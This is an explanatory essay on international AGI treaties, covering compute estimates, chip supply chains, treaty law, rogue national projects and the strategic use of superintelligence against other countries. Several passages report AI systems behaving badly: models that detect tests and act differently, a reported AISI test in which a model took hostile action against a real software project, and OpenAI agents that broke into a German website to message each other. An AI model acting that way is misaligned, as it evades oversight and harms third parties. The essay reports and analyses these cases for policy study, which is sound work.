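# International AGI treaties as a means to prevent rogue national AI projects and the use of superintelligence against other countries

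## AGI, superintelligence and international agreements: the basics

An international AGI treaty would be an agreement in which states accept limits on how they build or use very capable artificial intelligence. People who propose such treaties mostly worry that a country might build a system it cannot control, or that it might keep control of the system and use it against other countries. By December 2026 states had concluded no such treaty, though researchers and campaigners had drafted several. Following the debate requires some technical background, mostly about computer chips, and a little international law.

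### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, such as law, engineering, scientific research and running an organisation. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all of it. Both definitions require breadth, so a program that beats every human at chess is not a superintelligence, and neither is one that proves theorems no mathematician could prove but would fail at running a company or negotiating a ceasefire. Researchers have no agreed test for either term, and people who accept the same definition can still disagree about whether a system meets it.

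The US government now uses "superintelligence" in another sense. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI (The White House, 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*). The order gives SI the definition that the US Code already gave AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). It covers any "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set, which would include a spam filter. The president's science adviser also had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), but in early December Giella still found agencies using "SI" and "AI" on the same web page.

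The difference matters when reading diplomatic documents. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the planned topic was AI in general. The technology industry mostly writes "superintelligence" as one word and uses it in the narrower sense.

### How a frontier model is made

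A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. Today's frontier models are very large neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Developers start with random weights and feed the network text, code and images. At each step, the network predicts what comes next, and a computer measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks such as repairing software or solving mathematical problems, and the training process rewards success.

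This whole process is the training run, and it produces a file of weights. The file is small for the effort that goes into it. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, put the size of that Chinese model at 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file would take up 3 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep it on their own servers and sell access.

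"Compute" is the field's word for the computing power that goes into training a model or running it. Researchers state the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Developers often keep the total to themselves, so outsiders estimate it. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which draws on a database that the research group Epoch AI maintains, describes two main methods. The first counts operations from the size of the network and the amount of data. A common rule of thumb is

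training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data,

where a token is a fragment of a word. The second method starts from the hardware. Suppose a laboratory discloses that it trained a model on 30,000 H100s for 45 days. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that analysts use as a yardstick, so that they state the capacity of other chips in "H100-equivalents". One H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, and a real training run might get 40% of that. Forty-five days is about 3.9 million seconds, so

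30,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.9 × 10^6) ≈ 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

These figures are rough. Even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

The highest training compute estimate in the database is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, according to Our World in Data. This is twenty times the compute in the example above and would take about 600,000 H100s running for the same 45 days. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. About half of the notable models have no compute estimate, and many of those are among the newest and strongest, so larger runs than GPT-6 Astra's may already have happened.

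Developing advanced AI takes more than chips. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a given number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. Proposals that cap the FLOP used in a training run therefore usually need a way to revise the cap. Developers also need data, a great deal of electricity, and researchers who can invent better algorithms and deal with problems during training. Compute also matters after training, because the number of chips a country or company has determines how many copies of a model it can run at once and how long each copy can spend on a problem.

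Chips are probably the easiest of these ingredients to count. A frontier training run takes hundreds of thousands of them, and nearly all come through the same few factories. Algorithms and weights are harder to track, because a researcher can carry an algorithm across a border in their head and a thief can carry the weights on a drive.

### Where the chips come from

Nvidia designs its AI chips and pays other companies to make them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip components explorer* identifies three critical components. Logic wafers do the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory supplies data fast enough to keep them running, and advanced packaging joins the two. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the wafers and does the packaging. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply the memory.

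Further back in the supply chain, the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, according to an undated overview by MacroPolo, a think tank on the Chinese economy. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. According to the same overview, TSMC makes 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and Samsung is the only other firm able to make them at scale.

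Few companies supply advanced chips because each production step rests on decades of engineering that outsiders find very hard to copy, and because a new factory costs tens of billions of dollars before it sells a competitive chip. Buyers want the best chip on the market, so the leader gets the orders and the money to stay ahead. There are also few buyers. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's advanced packaging in 2025.

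China has been building its own supply chain, so far with weaker results. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's Ascend chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates the site's capacity at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### The frontier in December 2026

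American companies lead in AI, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a benchmark index to compare models over time. On 3 December 2026, the highest-scoring public model on that index was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot, with 337.

Raschka converted that difference into time by finding the day on which a closed public model first reached Kimi's score. An earlier Claude had done so 93 days before the comparison, so the best Chinese open-weight model trailed by about three months. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it widened because a month passed without a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

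The three-month lead is short, but it is only between public models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that these models are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, which makes the size of the gap hard to judge. Some of the evidence is public, however. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mills also reported that the internal models do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field, so as far as anyone outside the companies could tell, superintelligence in the strict sense did not exist in late November 2026. Whether some of these systems already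 count as AGI depends on how much their remaining weaknesses matter.

The gap between the two countries is much larger in hardware than three months would suggest. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) summarised Epoch AI figures that put the United States' share of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022 at 72%, and at 78% for the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, partly because of export controls and partly because it relies more on weaker chips. All other countries together have less than a fifth of the computing power.

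China has three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres, according to Liang (2026) in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. The largest sites, including some still under construction, amount to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, which implies a world total of around 44 million. A training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would therefore occupy a little over 1% of the world's AI chips for six weeks. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so any such count goes out of date quickly.

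### Kinds of international agreement

A treaty is a legally binding agreement between states, whatever its title. Conventions and protocols are usually treaties too, including the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI. Governments negotiate and sign a text, then commit themselves to it by ratifying it. Most need approval at home before they can ratify. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate. Once a treaty is in force, the states that have ratified it are its parties, and the rest are non-parties.

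A political commitment is a declaration or joint statement in which governments state what they intend to do. A government that breaks one loses trust and reputation but violates no law. Leaders can agree to one quickly, and their successors can abandon it about as quickly. Some have still mattered a good deal. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which was not a treaty, 35 states including the United States and the Soviet Union accepted Europe's borders and a list of human rights.

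Confidence-building measures aim only to stop governments from misreading each other. States tell one another about missile tests in advance, invite observers to exercises, or set up a direct line for emergencies. Washington and Moscow opened theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. It was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone of legend. Berkowitz noted that some people have compared this link to the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026.

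Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules for treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A non-party may therefore do what the treaty forbids, unless another rule prohibits it. For example, custom that states generally accept as law can bind a country that never signed a treaty, and all members of the United Nations have agreed in advance to carry out the Security Council's binding decisions.

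States can usually withdraw from treaties they have joined. Most arms control treaties have an exit clause, and the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is typical. A party may leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". North Korea invoked the clause in 2003. Where a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave only if the parties meant to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and the state must give twelve months' notice.

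Treaties also bind governments, while private companies own most of the chips and do most of the training. Each party therefore has to carry out its obligations through its own law. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, requires each party to make the forbidden activities a crime for anyone on its territory. If a parliament refuses to pass the necessary law, its government remains bound by the treaty and cannot use the refusal as an excuse.

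Agreements differ in purpose as well as legal form. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but left states free to make and store them, and several did so on a large scale. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and later the Chemical Weapons Convention went further and banned making them. Other agreements only require states to warn each other. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states adopted a convention that obliges a country to notify others of a nuclear accident if the radiation could reach them.

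Bans on use, bans on construction and agreements to give warning could all be applied to AI. A ban on use would let a state own a superintelligence but not use it against another country's people, power grid or armed forces. A ban on construction would apply before anyone had such a system, so it would have to cover chips, data centres and training runs. An agreement to give warning would oblige a government to tell others when, for instance, a model had escaped its developer's control and might be running on computers abroad.

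## Two dangers: rogue national projects and superintelligence used against other countries

People who want states to agree on limits to superintelligence usually have one of two fears. A country might keep developing it while others hold back, then lose control of what it builds. Or the country might keep control, and its government might use the system against other countries. The same project could pose both dangers at different times, but they threaten different people, so they give different governments a reason to object.

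### What makes a national project rogue

A rogue national project is an effort, run, backed or tolerated by a state, to build AGI or superintelligence outside limits that other states have accepted or are trying to set. "Rogue" here describes a government's behaviour towards other governments. Other papers use the word differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses "rogue AI" to mean a system that pursues goals its makers never intended. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses "rogue actors" to mean terrorists and small pariah states.

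These differences matter because a treaty binds governments. A government can accept a limit, admit inspectors and order its own laboratories to stop. A treaty can't bind a criminal gang or an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, so it can only get governments to cooperate against them. A rogue national project could still lead to either problem, since it might lose control of its system or have its weights stolen.

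By December 2026 no international agreement limited how capable an AI system a state could build, so no national project was rogue in the sense of breaking one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give an example of such a limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. A cluster of 30,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed would cross the upper limit in about 23 hours. The estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra is more than 900 times that limit.

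If the draft were in force, any new run on that scale would breach it. No such rule exists yet, so someone who calls an American or Chinese project "rogue" today is either criticizing its conduct or predicting that a rule will prohibit it.

The words "trying to set" in the definition cover the period when states are still negotiating. A government that rushed to finish a training run before a treaty took effect would break no obligation, but the other negotiators could fairly say that it was defeating the purpose of the talks. A country with a long lead could abuse this part of the definition by proposing limits that hold other countries at their current level, then calling any country that tries to catch up a rogue.

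### Five cases

Suppose a treaty that caps training compute is in force, and the United States, China and most other countries have joined.

The clearest breach would be a party exceeding the cap in a hidden data centre. The Soviet Union set a bad precedent when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran an enormous secret programme to make the weapons it had renounced. Scher and colleagues expect every party to want assurance that the others have no secret projects, and providing that assurance is a central aim of their draft.

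A state that never joined a treaty might race openly without breaking any promise. It would still fit the definition of "rogue", since it would be building outside limits that others have accepted, but the label has more force when more countries have accepted those limits. India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their nuclear tests in 1998 did not violate it. The Security Council condemned the tests anyway, and it could do so with some authority because nearly every other country had joined. If only three countries had accepted a limit on AI, calling another country "rogue" would express little more than disapproval.

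Military programmes are harder to classify. Some countries exempt their armed forces from their own AI laws, so a military project could comply with every law at home and still exceed the cap. The project is rogue if the treaty covers military work, regardless of any exemption at home. If the negotiators left military work out, perhaps because no great power would sign otherwise, the project doesn't break the treaty, however dangerous it is.

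A private company's project also meets the definition of a rogue national project if its government tolerates it. The treaty obliges the government to apply the cap to everyone on its territory, so the state is tolerating the project if officials know about the run and could stop it but choose not to. If the company has deceived them, the project becomes a national one only when they find out and do nothing.

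Other countries may not see that difference. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. That view has some basis for American AI companies in general, since in 2025 the Pentagon made awards worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

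The last case is a party that withdraws from the AGI treaty and, once its notice period ends, lawfully starts a large training run. North Korea tested a nuclear device three years after announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a state with enough chips could finish a training run of GPT-6 Astra's size in about six weeks, half the notice period in the nuclear treaty. The other parties would probably call the project rogue, and under this definition they would be right, even though the state had followed the AGI treaty's procedure.

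A project can be rogue without being illegal or careless. A project that obeys every agreed limit might still lose control of its system if the limits are too loose.

### Why loss of control and hostile use divide countries differently

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Rendall and colleagues explain how this could happen. Developers train a system by rewarding what it does, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, so they cannot infer from good behaviour which goal the system has learned. The difference may appear only after deployment. Testing helps less than it used to, because frontier systems can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes behave differently when they do. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a superintelligence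 with the wrong goal might take power from people without being hostile to them.

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the evidence so far comes from weaker systems. Rendall and colleagues cite two incidents from the summer of 2026 as evidence that AI systems already break rules knowingly in pursuit of reward. One involved OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, and the other took place at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In the institute's test, Claude Mythos 5 took hostile action against a real software project, though the institute says no harm resulted. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so the incident is better evidence of what such a model is disposed to do than of how often it would do it in normal use.

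Experts are divided. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues describe, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

If a project loses control of its AI, its own country is also in danger. The data centres are on its territory, and its government's computers are probably within easy reach. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, includes the possibility that a misaligned system would disempower both the United States and China. Everyone therefore has a reason to object, including the government paying for the project. If that government carries on, it is usually because it thinks the risk is small or that a rival will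 take the same risk anyway. Better evidence could change its mind about the size of the risk.

Hostile use is different because the builder expects to gain. If a state has a superintelligence that reliably obeys it, its rivals have strong reasons to object, but its allies may feel safer and uninvolved countries may not care much. More evidence will not settle the dispute, because the state and its rivals can agree on all the facts and still want opposite things.

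Progress in safety research can even make this disagreement worse. If engineers showed that a system would always follow its government's orders, that government would have less reason to hold back, and its rivals would have more to fear. Citizens of the country that built it might also have mixed feelings, because a leader with an obedient superintelligence would need soldiers, officials and taxpayers much less than leaders do now.

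The two dangers sometimes occur together. In 2017, malicious software spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the Russian oil company Rosneft reported an attack on its servers. The American and British governments later attributed the software to the Russian military. A state that used a superintelligence as a weapon could lose control of it in much the same way, and on a far larger scale.

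### How a state could use superintelligence against another

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that advises the government, have studied what AGI could mean for national security. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might produce a decisive "wonder weapon", shift the balance of power, help amateurs make dangerous weapons, become an independent actor, and make the world less stable while countries race to build it. The first two problems concern what a state could do with a system it controls.

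Mitre's example of a wonder weapon was a cyberattack. Power grids, water systems, banks and hospitals run on networked computers, and states already break into them. In December 2015 a cyberattack cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2024 American agencies warned that hackers working for the Chinese state had got into the networks of US critical infrastructure and stayed there. A shortage of skilled people limits how many of these operations a state can run at once. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a model that could supply a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. A country with such a model might attempt what he called a "splendid first cyber strike". In nuclear strategy, a splendid first strike is one that leaves the enemy unable to hit back.

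A second possibility is new weapons, which the political scientist James Fearon discusses in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks that AI could greatly improve drones and targeting, and that this would matter most against countries without nuclear weapons. He worries less about states using biological weapons than about individuals and laboratory accidents, partly because a state that released a disease would struggle to protect its own people from it.

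A superintelligence could also try to turn a country's people against their government or each other. Rendall and colleagues cite *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), which reports that current systems already persuade better than skilled people do. However, persuading one person in a conversation is much easier than persuading a whole country. Fearon considers it fanciful that AI could persuade a huge majority of whatever its owner wanted. He expects propaganda to leave people more divided and less willing to trust anyone, which would still help an attacker who only wanted to weaken a rival.

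The attack with the largest consequences would be on a rival's nuclear deterrent, its ability to answer any attack with a devastating nuclear strike. If a state could take that ability away, little would deter it from attacking the rival in other ways.

A state with superintelligence might not need to attack other countries to coerce them. If their governments believed it could disarm them or shut down their hospitals, it could demand territory, trade terms or a change of leader without ever carrying out the threat. A treaty that banned only the use of superintelligence would not solve this problem, because the state could keep its system and other governments would still infer what it could do.

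### Evidence on AI and cyberattacks in 2026

Of these uses, cyberattack has the most evidence behind it. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) points out that Anthropic's Mythos model has shown that AI can discover software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

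Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of these flaws, and that share has hardly changed. But the total number of flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has doubled too. That works out at roughly 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, up from fewer than 700 the year before.

Repairs have been slower. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of AI discoveries. The ledger marked 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers.

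These numbers show that AI has made flaws much easier to find, but they are weak evidence of what one state could do to another. Public databases list flaws that someone chose to disclose, usually so that others could fix them, whereas a state that plans to use a flaw keeps it secret. None of the figures covers attacks by one country on another's grid or hospitals. Breaking into a network also doesn't guarantee that an attacker can keep a country's power off. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, engineers went to the substations, operated the equipment by hand and restored power within hours.

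Defenders can use the same models, and nobody knows which side will benefit more in the long run. Fearon suggests that if every military suspects someone has tampered with its systems, each will be less sure that its own plans will work, which could make governments slightly more reluctant to start a war.

### The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

The strongest claim about hostile use is that superintelligence would let its owner dominate every other country permanently. Researchers call this a decisive strategic advantage, a term that Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Patell and Guest use a definition from a forthcoming paper by Coates, under which a state has this advantage if it can secure the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and keep doing so indefinitely. This standard is so demanding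 that the United States, which has had the world's strongest military for decades, has never come close to meeting it.

The argument has five steps:

1. One state's AI gets far ahead of everyone else's.
2. The state turns that lead into much better weapons, intelligence and industry.
3. With these it can reduce any retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it is willing to bear.
4. Its leaders are prepared to act on this, or can make others believe that they are.
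5. It can stop its rivals from ever catching up.

Supporters of the argument rely heavily on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so a small lead quickly grows into a large one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that a lead of "mere months could be decisive". Hendrycks and colleagues compare the only country with superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They also describe a weaker outcome, "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can overpower its rivals in most ways but remains vulnerable to their nuclear weapons.

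The danger depends on the size of the lead. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that very advanced AI might easily defeat a country with today's systems, but might fail against one whose systems are only slightly behind. If the true gap between American and Chinese systems is as short as the three months between their public models, and stays that short, the first step fails and the others hardly matter. The same is true if spies keep closing the gap. But if AI research speeds itself up, a three-month lead could come to mean a very large difference in capability.

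### Could an attacker survive the retaliation?

Most of the dispute is about the third step. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and to dominate one of them completely, a state would have to be confident that it could survive nuclear retaliation. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) make this a condition of any decisive military advantage.

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed whether AI could help a country prevent nuclear retaliation. An attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications through which leaders order a launch, or shoot down the missiles that survive. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI could help with each of these, but that none is likely to work well enough.

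Some simple arithmetic shows how high the bar is. Suppose that a country has 300 warheads and that an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent of each other, the probability of destroying all of them is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05,

so the attacker has a 95% chance of leaving at least one, and on average three would survive. If the chance per warhead rises to 99.9%, the probability of complete success is about 74%. The attacker would still be accepting a one-in-four risk of a nuclear reply. Real warheads are not independent, because all those on one submarine survive or sink together. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200.

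The attacker could not rehearse any of this, and a president whose own cities are at stake would find it hard to trust a system that nobody had tried against the real target. Defenders also have cheap ways to add doubt, such as decoys and netting over roads, which don't require advanced AI. Even if an attacker destroyed the enemy's leadership, retaliation might follow. British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister may have ordered a nuclear response, and the Soviet Union built a system to launch one automatically.

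Missile defence has a similar problem. Winter-Levy mentions a cost estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but certainly not Russia's.

Strategists disagree about how much retaliation a government could bear, which is a political question. Many academics hold that even a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. The US government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that reducing the damage matters a great deal. On that view, a country that used AI to destroy most of an enemy's arsenal would gain real power, even if some weapons survived.

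Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful that people can judge whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, and suggest that we may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon anticipates this objection. He argues that if we may credit AI with any power that physics allows, we can imagine endless threats with no defence against them, and no policy makes more sense than another except destroying all such research at once. The limits Fearon identifies on what can be tested and known in advance apply to any attacker, however clever. But he lists only defences that people have thought of, and a superintelligence might find ways round them that nobody has foreseen.

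### How long would it take to build?

A superintelligence might design a better interceptor in an afternoon, but a state would still have to build the factory, make thousands of interceptors, test them and train the crews. Fearon expects these delays to give rivals time to respond. He also thinks the state that gains most from AI may be the one best at reorganising its defence industry, which depends on politics as much as on technology.

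Pimpale makes the most detailed case on the other side, arguing that disarming a nuclear power has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He estimates that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the leading country's cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, while its rivals' costs stayed the same. In his example, a defender who fires $10 million interceptors at $1 million missiles goes bankrupt before the attacker does, but if each interceptor cost $100,000, the attacker would go bankrupt first.

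That example needs a hundredfold fall in price, however. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and decoys would still favour the side firing the missiles. Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend between 31% and 51% of their money on production and the rest on research, sales and administration. If AI did all of that other work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require eliminating most of the cost of production. Pimpale argues that parts would become much cheaper, because their prices mostly reflect engineering and testing, so a large saving is plausible. But this is a forecast about the mid-2030s, and rivals would see the factories being built and the satellites being launched.

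A sudden advantage is most likely to come from software, because it does not require building factories. A state could use AI to analyze intelligence it has already collected, or to find weaknesses in a rival's networks, and outsiders might not notice. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that this could create dangerous periods if AI improves faster than other countries can adapt.

### Would a state use the advantage, and would it last?

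The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to fear of another war and partly to what the American public would tolerate. This is only one case, and other leaders might choose differently. Pimpale adds that more accurate weapons would kill far fewer people than Cold War planners expected, which could weaken the taboo against using them.

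An overwhelming technological advantage has not always brought political control either. The United States had much better weapons than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and it lost both wars. Winter-Levy also notes that the United States and South Korea have a combined economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's and still cannot make the North give up what it cares about most. A superintelligence might run an occupation better than the American army did, but there is no evidence on that yet.

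According to Patell and Guest, Coates concludes that a country that alone had powerful AI would be unlikely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because too many difficult technical conditions would have to hold at once. That seems right for advantages over nuclear-armed rivals in the next few years. The case is much weaker if AI progress becomes so fast that the leader is years ahead before anyone can respond. Mitre and Predd treat a sudden wonder weapon as possible but do not call it likely.

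Patell and Guest point out that rival governments could see American AI as a threat to their survival even if the advantage turned out to be impossible, and some might consider a pre-emptive attack.

Doubts that superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage rest mainly on nuclear retaliation, so they offer little reassurance to most countries. Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 184 have no nuclear weapons. Some of these have nuclear-armed allies, but must hope those allies would risk a nuclear war to defend them. Against the others, an attacker would not have to find and destroy nuclear submarines. A large lead in drones and cyberattacks could be enough, even if it fell well short of what researchers mean by a decisive strategic advantage.

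## Why one country's own laws are not enough

A government worried about superintelligence can start by passing a law of its own, without asking any other country. The argument that such laws can't deal with rogue national projects or hostile use has five premises:

1. The harm would cross borders.
2. A law binds only those within its maker's reach.
3. If one country stops, others continue and catch up.
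4. Governments exempt their own military and intelligence work.
5. A government can repeal or ignore its own rules when it feels threatened.

A country can't protect itself by legislating at home if the danger may come from somewhere its law doesn't reach. Its law won't reassure other countries either if it may not last and leaves out the projects they fear most.

Few people argue that one country's laws would be enough. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical blog post from Astral Codex Ten, a supporter keeps proposing that America and China both pause, and an opponent keeps answering that China would win if America paused alone. The supporter doesn't think a unilateral pause would work either. People do disagree about how much of the problem domestic law can solve.

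### Harm abroad and the reach of the law

Using superintelligence against another country crosses borders by definition, and small losses of control over AI have already crossed them. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes how, in May 2026, OpenAI's models hacked into a German website and turned it into a message board for each other. Reuters reported the incident in September, when OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks without telling the public.

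That incident was very far from a catastrophe, but it shows the limits of national law. Germany can investigate a break-in after it happens, but preventing the next one means controlling how a company in California trains and contains its models. German or European rules can do that only to the extent that the company wants something from Europe.

Under international law, a state may often legislate about conduct abroad that harms it, but it may not send police or inspectors into another country without that country's consent. Governments are also immune in other countries' courts for most of their official acts. Domestic law is therefore weakest against a project that a foreign state runs itself.

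Export controls are one way a country can extend its reach. American rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology, and in 2020 they forced TSMC to stop supplying Huawei. Sometimes such controls work only because another government agrees. ASML needed a Dutch licence to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, and in 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government declined to renew it.

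Chips also get past export controls. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the reported diversion of Nvidia chips to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang denied knowing about it (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). And controls on new chips don't restrict how a country uses the chips it already has.

A government can also influence foreign companies by setting conditions on access to its customers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI let the authorities block foreign services that break Chinese rules. The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill, defines developers as entities operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which would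 probably include a Chinese company selling to Americans.

A foreign company that wants to sell to a country's customers will usually comply with that country's laws. But a secret military project has no customers to lose, so restricting market access does little to stop it.

### What a pause by one country buys

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, they expect the next developer to catch up in a couple of years.

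A small formula shows why a longer pause does not help. Suppose that the leading country would reach some dangerous capability on date T, that its nearest rival is a time L behind, and that the leader pauses for a time D. If the rival carries on at its usual speed, the first country to get there does so at

T + min(D, L).

If the leading country pauses alone, it delays the danger by the length of the pause or by its lead over the nearest rival, whichever is shorter. Suppose the leader would have reached the dangerous capability in January 2029 and the rival is six months behind. A three-year pause then delays the danger only until July 2029, when the rival has the capability and the leader does not.

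Measurements from late 2026 fall on both sides of MIRI's figure for L. Raschka compared public models and found the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind the best closed one. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). American companies also have stronger models they have not released, which would add an unknown amount to the gap. Six months still looks like a reasonable round figure, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

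After catching up, China would have to go further without an American model to follow, and with much less hardware. Its tenth of the world's AI computing power is about 4.4 million H100-equivalents. A six-week training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would use roughly 14% of that. A run four times as large, about one year's growth at the recent rate, would use more than half. Gathering the chips would be difficult because they belong to many owners and many are weak. A determined government could probably do it, but progress at the frontier would be slower than it is now.

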